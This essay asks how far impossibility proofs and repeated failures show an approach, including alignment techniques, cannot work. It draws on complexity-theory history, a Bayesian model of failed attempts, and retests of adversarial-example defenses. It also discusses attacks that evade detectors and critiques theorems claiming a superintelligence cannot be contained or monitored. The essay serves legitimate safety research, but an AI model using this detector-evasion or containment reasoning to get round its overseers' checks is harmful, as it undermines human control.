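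"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes much of the hallucination that persists after training to grading. Nine of the ten popular tests it examines give no credit for "I don't know," so a model scores better by guessing. The paper proposes stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, guessing raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 90% sure.

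The counterexample from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, a program that knows a fixed list of answers, shows that the theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable. It doesn't show that anyone knows how to eliminate hallucination while keeping a model useful. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (May 2026), they reported that the problem persisted even in state-of-the-art models.

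Letting a model say "I don't know" also has limits that no training can remove. In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) considers a program that must reply "yes", "no" or "I don't know" whenever it is asked whether a mathematical statement is true. For any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, no such program can answer "yes" to every statement the axioms prove and "no" to every statement they refute, even if it may decline all the others. A program that never makes a mistake must therefore decline some questions that have a proof or a refutation. This limit does not apply to arithmetic with addition alone, where an algorithm can settle every question. Imamura stresses that the theorem does not predict how often deployed models hallucinate.

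### Where to look after an impossibility proof

Lipton advises treating an impossibility proof as a direction for research. If no method of type X can solve a problem, we should look carefully at methods outside X and check whether X really includes everything someone might try. Lipton complains that people often justify the choice of X by anecdote or personal experience.

One of his examples is an early twentieth-century argument that no chemical rocket could reach orbit. The physics was correct and the estimates of fuel energy were reasonable, but the argument implicitly assumed that the rocket's mass stays constant, when a rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel. The error also suggested a better design, a rocket built in stages, which loses mass faster by dropping its empty parts.

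A reader of Lipton's essay adds the example of sorting a list. In the worst case, any method that sorts a million numbers by comparing two at a time needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons. If the numbers have six digits, a computer can instead put them into ten piles by last digit, collect the piles in order, and repeat this for each other digit. That takes six passes through the list and no comparisons between numbers.

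## What experts believed impossible, and how often they were right

Often nobody has proved that something is impossible, and the main evidence is that experts are sure it is. Complexity theory is a good field for testing how reliable such conviction is, because proofs and algorithms have since settled many of the questions.

### Matrix multiplication

The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers uses n³ multiplications, n for each of the n² entries in the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reports that for centuries people thought this was the fastest way. In 1969 Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that multiplying two 2-by-2 tables takes at least eight multiplications, but he found a way to do it with seven.

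Strassen's method replaces the eighth multiplication with 14 extra additions. This saves work when the four entries are large tables, because adding large tables takes much less work than multiplying them. If we split a 1,024-by-1,024 table into quarters and keep splitting the quarters, ten times in all, the number of multiplications falls from 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion) to 7¹⁰ (about 282 million).

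Many theorists then moved to the other extreme and became confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication was exactly 2, the lowest value possible, since the answer has n² entries to write down. The best upper bound had fallen to 2.522 by 1981 but hardly moved after 1990. Theorists used barrier theorems to attribute this slowdown to the laser method, so those who believed the exponent was 2 had no need to change their minds.

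In 2005 Henry Cohn, Robert Kleinberg, Balázs Szegedy and Christopher Umans stated two conjectures, either of which would have implied that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 2. But Umans told Quanta Magazine that "it's hard to distinguish scientific thinking from wishful thinking" on this question, and that he wanted the exponent to be 2 because it would be beautiful. When Virginia Vassilevska Williams asked Strassen whether 2 was possible, he said no five times in a row. Aaronson often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that it is 2, and was skeptical because he saw no strong argument either way.

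After OpenAI lowered the upper bound on the exponent to 9/4, Gasarch discussed whether the new bound could be optimal in a post titled *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026). He had thought an earlier bound, 2.371177, too ugly to be the true exponent, but 2.25 was "a very pretty number," and he planned to believe it was optimal if nobody improved on it within 23 days. OpenAI proved it optimal 30 days after the post. Gasarch had expected either a better algorithm or a long time without progress, and he wrote afterward on Computational Complexity, "It never occurred to me that 2.25 would be proven optimal."

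Zhou briefly explains where 9/4 comes from by assigning values to computations so that no algorithm can produce something with a higher value than what it started from. We can picture the two input tables and the answer at the tips of a tripod with arms of length 1, so that each pair is a distance of 2 apart. Each pair shares one kind of label. For instance, the first table and the answer have the same row numbers. Each kind of label contributes its pair's distance times log n, so the whole multiplication has a value of (2 + 2 + 2) × log n = 6 log n. In the same system, R separate multiplications of single numbers have a value of (8/3) log R. If an algorithm multiplies the tables by combining R such products, (8/3) log R must be at least 6 log n, so R must be at least n^(9/4).

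The hard part is proving that consistent prices like these exist. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's argument as a proof by contradiction. Repeatedly applying a faster algorithm could shrink a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows.

The result covers arithmetic circuits, which add, subtract, multiply and divide the entries, over any number system with division. Such a circuit needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 1,000, that is about 2.8 million, compared with 2.5 million from the best earlier lower bound, about 2.5n². The new bound is larger only for tables with more than about 600 rows. The Lean version covers circuits without division, which have the same exponent.

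The theorem doesn't cover Boolean circuits, which work on the individual bits of the numbers and might exploit them in ways that arithmetic cannot. Gasarch expects the same limit to hold there, but says the exponent might still be 2. Amanov and colleagues show that the exponent is 2, as people had hoped, when multiplying narrower tables of size n-by-√n and √n-by-n.

### Other limits that fell

In 1960 Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the century's leading mathematicians, told a Moscow seminar that multiplying two n-digit numbers must take on the order of n² steps. His reason seems to have been that people had multiplied numbers for thousands of years and would have found a faster method if one existed. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found a faster method within a week.

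To multiply 47 by 36, the school method uses four multiplications. Karatsuba's method uses three: 4 × 3 = 12, 7 × 6 = 42, and (4 + 7) × (3 + 6) = 99. Subtracting the first two results from the third leaves 45, the number of tens that the school method finds by calculating 4 × 6 + 7 × 3. The answer is 1,200 + 450 + 42 = 1,692. For two 1,024-digit numbers, applying Karatsuba's method repeatedly takes about 59,000 small multiplications instead of about a million.

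The obvious way to find out whether most of n bits are ones is to keep a count, which takes about n memory states. In 1983, Allan Borodin, Danny Dolev, Faith Fich and Wolfgang Paul conjectured that no program of polynomial length could find the answer with a fixed number of states, even if it read each bit many times. Andrew Yao proved the conjecture for two states.

In 1986 David Barrington showed that five states are enough to compute the majority. The states are like five cups with a ball under one of them. The program uses shuffle A only if one condition holds, and shuffle B only if a second condition holds. It does A, then B, then undoes A, then undoes B, skipping any step whose condition fails. If either condition fails, the remaining shuffles cancel and the ball ends where it began. If both hold, a suitable choice of A and B leaves the cups rearranged. The sequence therefore computes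 "first AND second," and the program can nest such sequences to compute the majority. With four cups or fewer, the method stops working after a few levels of nesting, so the smallest cases were misleading.

Researchers were surprised again in 1987, when Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi independently showed that a guide can convince a visitor with a poor memory that a maze has no route to the exit. A guide can prove that a route exists by walking it with the visitor, but most researchers had thought it impossible to prove that none exists, because the visitor cannot remember which rooms they have seen. The solution relies on counting. If the visitor knows that exactly 50 rooms are reachable, the guide can lead them to 50 rooms in numerical order, none of which is the exit. The visitor has to remember only the count and the last room number. They can learn the number 50 in a similar way,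 by working out how many rooms are within one step of the start, then two, and so on, using each count to check the next.

In 2025 Ryan Williams proved that a computer can carry out any computation of t steps using memory on the order of √(t log t). The previous record, t/log t, had stood since 1975. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the new figure is about 6 million and the old one about 25 billion. Researchers had shown that no method could do much better than the old record if each piece of data occupies its own space. But James Cook and Ian Mertz had found a way to calculate in memory that already holds other data and then restore that data, and Williams built on their work. He at first assumed his result must be wrong.

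Yao also made a conjecture about *hash tables*, which store items in numbered slots and try other slots when one is taken. Suppose each item goes into the first free slot tried. Yao conjectured in 1985 that when a fraction δ of the slots is empty, placing or finding the hardest items must take on the order of 1/δ tries on average. That is 1,000 tries for a table 99.9% full. Andrew Krapivin, an undergraduate who had not heard of the conjecture, came up with a better scheme. In 2025 he, Martín Farach-Colton and William Kuszmaul proved that on the order of (log 1/δ)² tries are enough, or about 100 in this example if we ignore constants.

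The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, breaks a signal such as a sound recording into frequencies. It takes about N log N steps for N samples, and many people thought no method could take fewer. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved this for methods that multiply only by numbers below a fixed size. OpenAI beat N log N very slightly in October 2026. In November, as Aaronson reports, it found that the true number of steps needed is about N√(log N) and proved a matching lower bound. By Morgenstern's theorem, the faster method must multiply by large numbers.

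### Counting the successes too

These cases are famous because the experts were wrong, so they don't show how often experts are wrong. For a fairer sample, we need a list made for another purpose. On October 11, 2026, Gasarch reviewed some of the results OpenAI had just released, in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026). Here are the first six.

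| Question | What experts expected | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many colors does the plane need if points one unit apart must differ? | No agreement between 5, 6 and 7 | At least 6 |
| If the reciprocals of a set of whole numbers add up to infinity, does it contain evenly spaced runs of every length? | Yes | Yes |
| Do van der Waerden numbers, which concern evenly spaced runs of a single color, grow faster than exponentially? | Yes | Yes |
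| In three or more dimensions, do points in a grid have about as few different distances as possible? | Yes | Yes |
| Can an algorithm always tell whether a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions? | Mostly no | No |
| Can we rearrange the standard ranking of unsolvable problems without changing any comparison? | Mostly no | No |

Five of the six questions turned out the way most experts expected, and the other had no expected answer. Gasarch was surprised that anyone could prove the answers. On the second question, he had thought that people might find a proof for runs of four numbers, but not for longer runs.

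The title of Gasarch's post favors conjectures that turned out to be true. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026), a guide to the same release, also includes refutations. In its combinatorics section, 12 titles contain the word "conjecture," and three of those indicate that the conjecture fails. If the other nine are all proofs, three-quarters of the conjectures were true.

Both lists contain only problems that AI solved, fewer than one in ten of those it attempted. The unsolved problems may have a different balance, though it's hard to say in which direction. A single counterexample can sometimes be enough to disprove a false conjecture, and it may be easier to find than a proof.

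A bigger limitation is that few of these conjectures are claims that no method can do something. Experts' recent record on such claims is worse. Gasarch was right about one of the four assumptions about algorithms in his old draft, and Fortnow's list includes new methods that beat N log N for both Fourier transforms and multiplying whole numbers. The samples therefore give more reason to trust experts about which mathematical statements are true than about what no algorithm can achieve.

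### Stated confidence about P and NP

Gasarch has polled researchers on P versus NP three times. The share who believed that P ≠ NP was 61% in 2002, 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Part of the rise came from people making up their minds, since 22 of the 100 respondents in 2002 gave no opinion. In the 2019 poll, 99% of those who had thought about the problem most believed that P ≠ NP.

Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it to 96% after the proof that VP ≠ VNP. The two-point drop increased his probability that P = NP by two thirds, from 3% to 5%.

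Aaronson and Fortnow both believe that P ≠ NP but disagree about how soon someone will prove it. The day after OpenAI released its lower bound for matrix multiplication, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far." He had never expected proving that the matrix multiplication exponent is above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

Eight days later, Fortnow predicted on the blog he shares with Gasarch that no person or machine would prove it in his lifetime. He argued that a proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every setting of a neural network's weights, and that we don't understand why neural networks work as well as they do. He compared setting language models to work on the problem to getting cavemen to cooperate on reaching the Moon. A commenter replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics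 in months, and that people could once have said the same about proving the best way to stack spheres, which also required ruling out every alternative.

Fortnow's and Gasarch's past forecasts give little reason to trust either of them on timing. In 2022 Fortnow wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of one of his proofs and checking it. In November 2026 he admitted on the Computational Complexity blog that he had failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years. Gasarch was right all along that the Unique Games Conjecture was true, but he kept changing when he expected a proof. In 2006 he predicted one by 2011, and in 2016 he predicted one by 2026. In January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years, and the proof came out that October.

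### Good and bad intuitions

Kolmogorov had little evidence for his belief except that nobody had found a faster method, and hardly anyone had looked for one. A long search can also mislead. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of n points has many more pairs exactly one unit apart than a suitable square grid does. An OpenAI model refuted this in 2026. OpenAI notes that people had believed the conjecture for decades, during which the best known construction hardly improved.

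Having a further reason to believe something is impossible helps, but it isn't enough, because several of the beliefs that turned out to be wrong were supported by a theorem. Yao's proof covered two memory states, Morgenstern's covered multiplication by small numbers, and the old limit on saving memory assumed that each piece of data has its own space. Each theorem ruled out some methods, and people guessed that the rest would fail too.

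In 2018 Subhash Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra proved a weaker version of the Unique Games Conjecture. If P ≠ NP, their theorem applies to every polynomial-time algorithm, but proving the full conjecture requires showing that an easier-looking version of the task is hard too. This seems to be stronger evidence than a complete proof that covers only a few methods, because no new polynomial-time method could get around it. Such evidence can still mislead, as it did with Yao's hashing conjecture. Yao had proved a limit on the average number of tries for every scheme of the relevant kind, but he guessed wrong about the hardest items.

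An explanation of *why* something should be impossible also helps. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that when a yes-or-no answer depends on a long string of random bits, a quantum computer can rarely find it by reading far fewer bits than an ordinary computer would. Known quantum speedups for such questions relied on patterns like repetition, which random bits lack. Aaronson and Ambainis also reduced the claim to a statement about polynomials, that some single bit always has a noticeable influence on the quantum computer's answer. An ordinary computer could then look up that bit, find the next influential one, and continue until the answer was nearly certain. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the statement with the help of a Claude model.

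The beauty of a bound turned out to be a poor guide to whether it could be improved. For matrix multiplication, 9/4 is a more beautiful exponent than 2.371177, but so is 2. For multiplying whole numbers, n log n looked like a natural limit until OpenAI's algorithm reduced the power of log n from 1 to 1 − 2⁻⁸². Others have since increased that reduction to 2^(−14.38), which still cuts the time to multiply trillion-bit numbers by less than 0.02%, before any overhead. Fortnow and Gasarch describe a similar case for a version of the traveling salesman problem. For 44 years the best efficient method guaranteed a tour at most 1.5 times the shortest, and some people thought 1.5 was optimal. In 2020 Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan lowered it by about 10⁻³⁶.

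These last beliefs ruled out any improvement at all, so a tiny one refuted them. Similarly, a small advance could refute the claim that no version of an alignment approach will ever help, but not the claim that no version will help enough to rely on.

Alignment has no comparable record of settled conjectures, so we can't check how often its experts are right when they call an approach hopeless. We can still ask them why they think so, and whether their reason would apply to a version nobody has tried.

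## How much repeated failure proves

People who call an alignment approach hopeless often argue that the next version will fail because many earlier ones have. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the same failures would be if a working version existed.

### Counting failures

Let p be the probability that the approach is unfixable, before we take any failures into account. Suppose that if a fix exists, each attempt has a chance q of finding it, independently of the others. Then n attempts will all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ if the approach is fixable, and with certainty if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the probability that the approach is unfixable after n failures is

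p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ).

Suppose someone starts out undecided about whether a fix exists (p = 0.5) and thinks that, if one does, each attempt has a 5% chance of finding it. The probability of twenty failures in a row would then be 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, if a fix exists. By Bayes' rule, the probability that no fix exists after those failures is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.36), or about 0.74.

This calculation assumes that the attempts fail independently, but people working on the same problem read the same papers and use the same tools, so they may all overlook the same thing. Suppose that half of the fixable cases need an idea that no attempt uses, so every attempt at them fails. If a fix exists, the probability of twenty failures is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.68, and the probability that no fix exists drops to about 0.60.

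| Failures | Probability of unfixable, independent attempts | Same, if half of fixable cases need an untried idea |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

The last column can never exceed two thirds. At the start, there is a 50% chance that the approach is unfixable, a 25% chance that an idea of the kind people are trying would fix it, and a 25% chance that only an untried kind of idea would. Repeated failures can rule out the second possibility, but they are equally likely under the other two, so the first stays twice as likely as the third.

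If someone initially gives probability p to the claim that an approach cannot be made to work, and believes that a share h of the fixable cases needs an untried idea, then repeated failures can raise that probability to at most p / (p + (1 − p)h). Someone who starts at 50% can reach 95% through failures alone only if they believe h is at most about 1 in 19.

### Ideas nobody has had yet

The philosopher Kyle Stanford gives a reason to think that h is often large. His *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when another theory, which nobody had thought of yet, fitted the evidence equally well. Charles Darwin, for example, supposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs and build the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parents and children might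 resemble each other because both grow from the same inherited material. Stanford calls such missed theories *unconceived alternatives*.

Recent mathematics supplies similar cases. Dana Moshkovitz worked for years toward a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reprints messages in which Moshkovitz says that OpenAI's proof uses a strange recursive construction of its own instead of the "long code" or "short code" familiar to specialists. Moshkovitz still suspects that a more natural proof exists.

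The idea missing from decades of failed attempts can also be short. Number theorists tried for decades to rule out *Landau–Siegel zeros*, hypothetical exceptions to the expected pattern of the prime numbers. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI model had ruled them out in an eight-page proof, which the mathematician Ben Green then cut to five pages.

Michael Devitt replied to Stanford in 2011 that scientists' methods have improved, so they may now miss less than Darwin's generation did. Stanford answered that peer review and competition for grants make modern scientists more cautious about unusual ideas. This disagreement is hard to settle, and the value of h for a particular alignment technique is largely a matter of judgment.

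Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger took a more favorable view of failed searches in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015). They considered cases where physicists have looked for a rival to a theory and found none, as some string theorists say has happened with string theory. Nobody knows how many rivals exist. If there are few, the theory is more likely to be right, and the search is also more likely to find nothing. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, finding nothing therefore raises the probability that the theory is right.

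The same reasoning applies to repairs, and the model above is consistent with it, since 0.60 is more than 0.50. But the proof doesn't establish how large the increase is. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger acknowledge that a search may fail because the problem is hard, and a failed search makes that explanation more likely too. The physicist Carlo Rovelli objected that calling such an increase "confirmation" is misleading, because scientists use the word for strong evidence and the increase may be tiny.

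Another physicist, Daniele Oriti, argued that when experiments are scarce, physicists need to keep developing rival theories. If they stop looking because they see no rivals, the absence of rivals is soon no longer evidence of anything. An alignment technique with a bad reputation has the same problem, because once people stop working on it, further years without a success don't count as more failed attempts.

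### Which failures count

The number of failures matters less than how much the attempts differed. Twenty failed attempts that all use the same idea count as one failure, which raises an undecided person's confidence that the approach cannot work only from 0.50 to 0.51. Ten failed attempts that use unrelated ideas are much better evidence, because they count separately and also leave fewer ideas untried, which lowers h.

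The chance q that an attempt succeeds, if the approach can work, depends on how much effort goes into the attempt. If the attempts are short side projects with a 0.5% chance each, twenty failures raise the probability that the approach cannot work only from 0.5 to about 0.53. This matters for young fields. Alex Turner, for example, has remarked on how little effort impact measures had received.

It also matters whether anyone found out why an attempt failed. If 12 of the 20 failures came from programming errors that would have ruined any version, only eight count, and the answer is 0.60 instead of 0.74. But if researchers trace one failure to something that every version must contain, they may be able to prove that the approach cannot work, and the other 19 failures would then matter little.

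### Defenses against adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input, such as a photo, with a change that people hardly notice but that makes an image classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers have published many defenses against them, and other researchers have retested those defenses, so failures are better documented in this field than in alignment.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) retested ten methods of detecting altered images, from seven papers. All ten could be defeated by an attacker who knew about the method. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector had caught 98.5% of altered pictures of handwritten digits when the attack ignored the detector. An attack designed to evade it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger.

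Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses accepted at a leading conference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Six failed completely and one partly. All seven made the classifier's mistakes harder to find with standard tests but did not remove them. Florian Tramèr and colleagues retested 13 more defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and got past all of them, although the inventors had tried to anticipate such tests. The 13 are not a random sample, because Tramèr and colleagues picked them as teaching examples.

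Of these 32 defenses, 30 failed at least in part. If each attempt had a 5% chance of succeeding when the approach can work, 30 independent failures would raise an undecided person's probability that it cannot work from 0.5 to 0.82. But the seven defenses with a common flaw are closer to one attempt than to seven, and Carlini and Wagner sort the ten detectors into four kinds. Tramèr and colleagues also noticed afterward that some of their 13 could fail in similar ways. Counting the seven as one attempt and the ten as four leaves at most 18 separate attempts, and 18 would raise the probability only to 0.72.

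Some of the failures also involved inadequate testing, which left inventors believing that their defenses worked. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe that other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose a defense, and attribute this largely to the difficulty of evaluating security. Alignment researchers should expect the same problem, because a technique that seems to work may only have passed a weak test.

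### What survived

In May 2017 Carlini and Wagner wrote that no defense so far could classify adversarial examples correctly. A month later Aleksander Mądry and colleagues posted a paper on a defense that has lasted. Their method, *adversarial training*, searches for the most harmful small change to each training image and then trains the network to classify the changed image correctly. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed training on altered images in 2014. Mądry's group searched much harder for the harmful changes, so in this case a known idea needed more effort.

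Both defenses that held up in the tests by Athalye and colleagues were forms of adversarial training. Mądry's network classified 47% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, when an attacker could shift every color value by up to about 3% of its range. Stronger tests later lowered that figure to 44%, but nobody has brought it near zero.

Another defense that has held up, *randomized smoothing*, comes with a proof. The method classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and takes the most common label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 that if the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label's share of the copies is *a*, no change to the image smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(*a*) can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and *a* = 99%, the limit is 0.5 × 2.33, or about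 1.16.

The proof covers every change up to a given total size, measured as a distance, including changes chosen by methods nobody has invented yet. It has a small chance of error because it relies on an estimate from a sample. On ImageNet, a large collection of photos, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers for 49% of test images against changes smaller than 0.5. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by first cleaning up the noisy copies with an image-generating model that other people had built for a different purpose.

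Adversarial training has improved as well. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test in 2024, and the best results in 2025 were close to that. Bartoldson's team predicted that accuracy would eventually level off near 90% as networks and datasets grew. People also got only about 90% right in a small experiment, because some of the permitted changes leave a picture that no longer shows the original object. Those pictures make 100% on this test unattainable, whatever the training method.

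The repeated failures showed that defenses were much harder to build than people had thought, and that particular kinds did not work. It would have been a mistake to conclude in early 2017 that no defense could give substantial protection. Researchers still don't know whether any defense can give nearly complete protection against realistic attackers.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that the failures made reviewers so skeptical that a new defense has to be almost perfect to get published, so authors have little reason to improve imperfect ones. If so, Oriti's worry has partly come true in this field, and the small number of recent successes is weaker evidence of impossibility than it looks.

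### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Networks trained to resist small changes to images usually make more mistakes on ordinary ones. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues used an artificial example to argue that this can be unavoidable. Each item in the example belongs to one of two classes. One strong clue points to the right class 95% of the time, and each of, say, 10,000 weak clues leans toward the right class by only 0.03, with random noise of size 1.

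The average of the weak clues is right more than 99% of the time, so an accurate classifier will use it. But an adversary who can shift every clue by 0.06 reverses the way the weak clues lean and makes their average wrong more than 99% of the time. The strong clue is too large for this shift to reverse, so a classifier that relies on it alone is right 95% of the time with or without the adversary. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this example any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy against the adversary.

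Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real image collections differ from the example, where the two classes overlap. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ in at least one color value by at least 21% of its range, nearly seven times the permitted change. A permitted change therefore cannot make an image of one class look like a training image of another, and some classifier must be both accurate and robust on these images.

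Both theorems are correct. Tsipras and colleagues showed that some tasks force a trade-off between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy on inputs altered to fool the classifier. Yang and colleagues gave evidence that common image tasks are not among them, but a classifier that does well on both can exist without anyone knowing how to train it. So far both kinds of accuracy have risen together. Mądry's network got 87% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images right and 44% of altered ones, while Bartoldson's gets about 94% and 74%. Networks with no defense still do better on ordinary images, at over 99%.

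### What large AI searches add

AI systems can make thousands of attempts in a few weeks and record each one, which should make failure more informative. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved ten open problems in mathematics. But an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* pointed out that the company had not said what its unsuccessful attempts involved. Without that information, nobody can estimate q.

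OpenAI disclosed more in October. It said the model had attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), and the release contained 372 sets of results, a success rate of about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems attempted. They also mention a 45% success rate in an earlier announcement, so the rate evidently depends heavily on the choice of problems and the effort spent on each.

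The model left more than 3,600 of the 4,000 problems unsolved. If half of the 4,000 were beyond all known techniques, the model solved about 19% of the other half, so its failure on a given problem would raise the probability that the problem was beyond known techniques only from 50% to 55%. Running the same model again would add less evidence than the formula suggests, because the runs share the same training and probably many of the same blind spots.

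The attempts also used little computing. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. For the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier, the company had used 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours. Its researchers also carried ideas from one team of agents to another, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. An effort on that scale may well solve a problem that the smaller one did not.

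The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, shows how quickly such a failure can become out of date. The conjecture is that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. OpenAI's October release proved that none of them is more than 3/8 away from the line. The number theorist Frank Calegari remarked that nobody had imagined proving so much without proving the whole hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that on November 20, news came that Anthropic's models had proved a more general version of the full hypothesis. At dinner the night before, someone had asked Aaronson whether AI would need several more years to prove the hypothesis. Until the news came, a reader could have taken OpenAI's partial result as a sign that its model had gone as far as existing methods allow.

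Gasarch considered a much longer search, asking whether it is safe to assume that known techniques are not enough if AI has not solved a problem within ten years. Gasarch answers "Probably not," for two reasons. AI may not make every connection between the different parts of mathematics in ten years, or ever, and companies may stop using their systems on such problems. In terms of the model, the first reason means that some combinations would remain untried, and the second means that the ten years might include far fewer than ten years of attempts.

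AI seems to be good at finding such connections. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' comments, Roman Sauer describes finding a favorite trick from his own papers in OpenAI's solutions to two almost unrelated problems. The November proof that VP ≠ VNP ends with a diagonalization, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book." A search that tries old techniques in unfamiliar areas leaves fewer ideas untried, so its failures should be stronger evidence of impossibility than those of a few specialists, though nobody knows how much stronger.

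Repeated failure would be easier to interpret if records showed how much effort went into each attempt. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a test of 68 open problems that AI systems must prove or disprove within a fixed budget, so the effort behind each failure is known. Because the systems look for both a proof and a disproof, a failure suggests that the problem is difficult but gives little reason to favor either answer. Failure to find a working version of an alignment technique would be easier to misread if nobody had looked equally hard for a proof that none exists.

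Such a search would also lack a reliable way to recognize success. Lean can fully check a proposed mathematical proof, but researchers would have to judge a proposed alignment technique using tests like those that 30 defenses passed before proper testing exposed their weaknesses.

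## Theorems said to rule out guaranteed alignment

Several papers offer mathematical proofs that nobody can guarantee an AI system's alignment. Researchers who surveyed impossibility theorems about AI sorted them into five groups by how they work: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, tradeoffs and intractability. Deduction theorems show that no proof or program can settle certain questions. Indistinguishability theorems show that a good system and a bad one can look the same to an observer. The best-known arguments against guaranteed alignment belong to these two groups. The researchers concluded that deduction theorems rule out 100% guarantees of security. They also found that some theorems are too specific or rely on unstated assumptions that limit their use.

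### Rice's theorem

The halting theorem concerns one question about programs, whether they stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended it to nearly every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property that meets two conditions:

- It depends only on what the program does with each input, not on how someone wrote the code.
- Some programs have it and others don't.

Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's behavior and that some programs have and others lack. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Never printing instructions for making a weapon is one example. The theorem doesn't cover having fewer than 100 lines, because that depends on the code itself, and a checker can count the lines.

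To see why, suppose we had a checker for the property "never prints the word *fire*." We could use it to find out whether any given program M stops on a given input. We write a new program that runs M on that input, hides M's output, and then prints "fire." The new program prints "fire" if and only if M stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

The same trick works for other properties. A program that runs forever without producing output either has the property or lacks it. We pick a program for which the opposite is true, and have the new program run it once M stops.

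### From halting to containment

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applied this reasoning to a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. A journal published a version of the argument in 2021. The argument assumes that the machine can run any program on any input, and that its language includes at least one operation that harms people and takes a finite time. The machine is "containable" if some control procedure stops it whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise.

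Such a procedure has to predict whether a program will harm people. A program that runs another program, M, in isolation and then performs a harmful operation will harm people exactly when M halts. A procedure that always predicted harm correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

The proof is correct, but it shows less than the title suggests. The definition requires the control procedure to let every harmless program run, but a procedure that never lets the machine act would prevent all harm. A monitor that runs the program and blocks the harmful operation when it comes up would also prevent harm, without predicting anything. In reality, harm is not a single operation that a monitor can recognize. This is a serious problem for containment, but it is unrelated to the halting problem.

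### Would the argument rule out safe elevators?

One way to test such an argument is to apply it to a device that people know how to make safe, such as an elevator, which must never move with its doors open. The proof works just as well if we replace the harmful operation with "start the motor while the doors are open," so no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever do this.

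An engineer can prove that an elevator controller is safe because they need to verify only that one controller and can write it so that the proof is easy. Suppose the controller for a ten-floor building tracks the floor, whether the doors are open, whether the elevator is moving up, moving down or stopped, and which of ten call buttons are lit. That makes 10 × 2 × 3 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440 combinations. A computer can quickly check that the controller never goes from a safe combination to an unsafe one.

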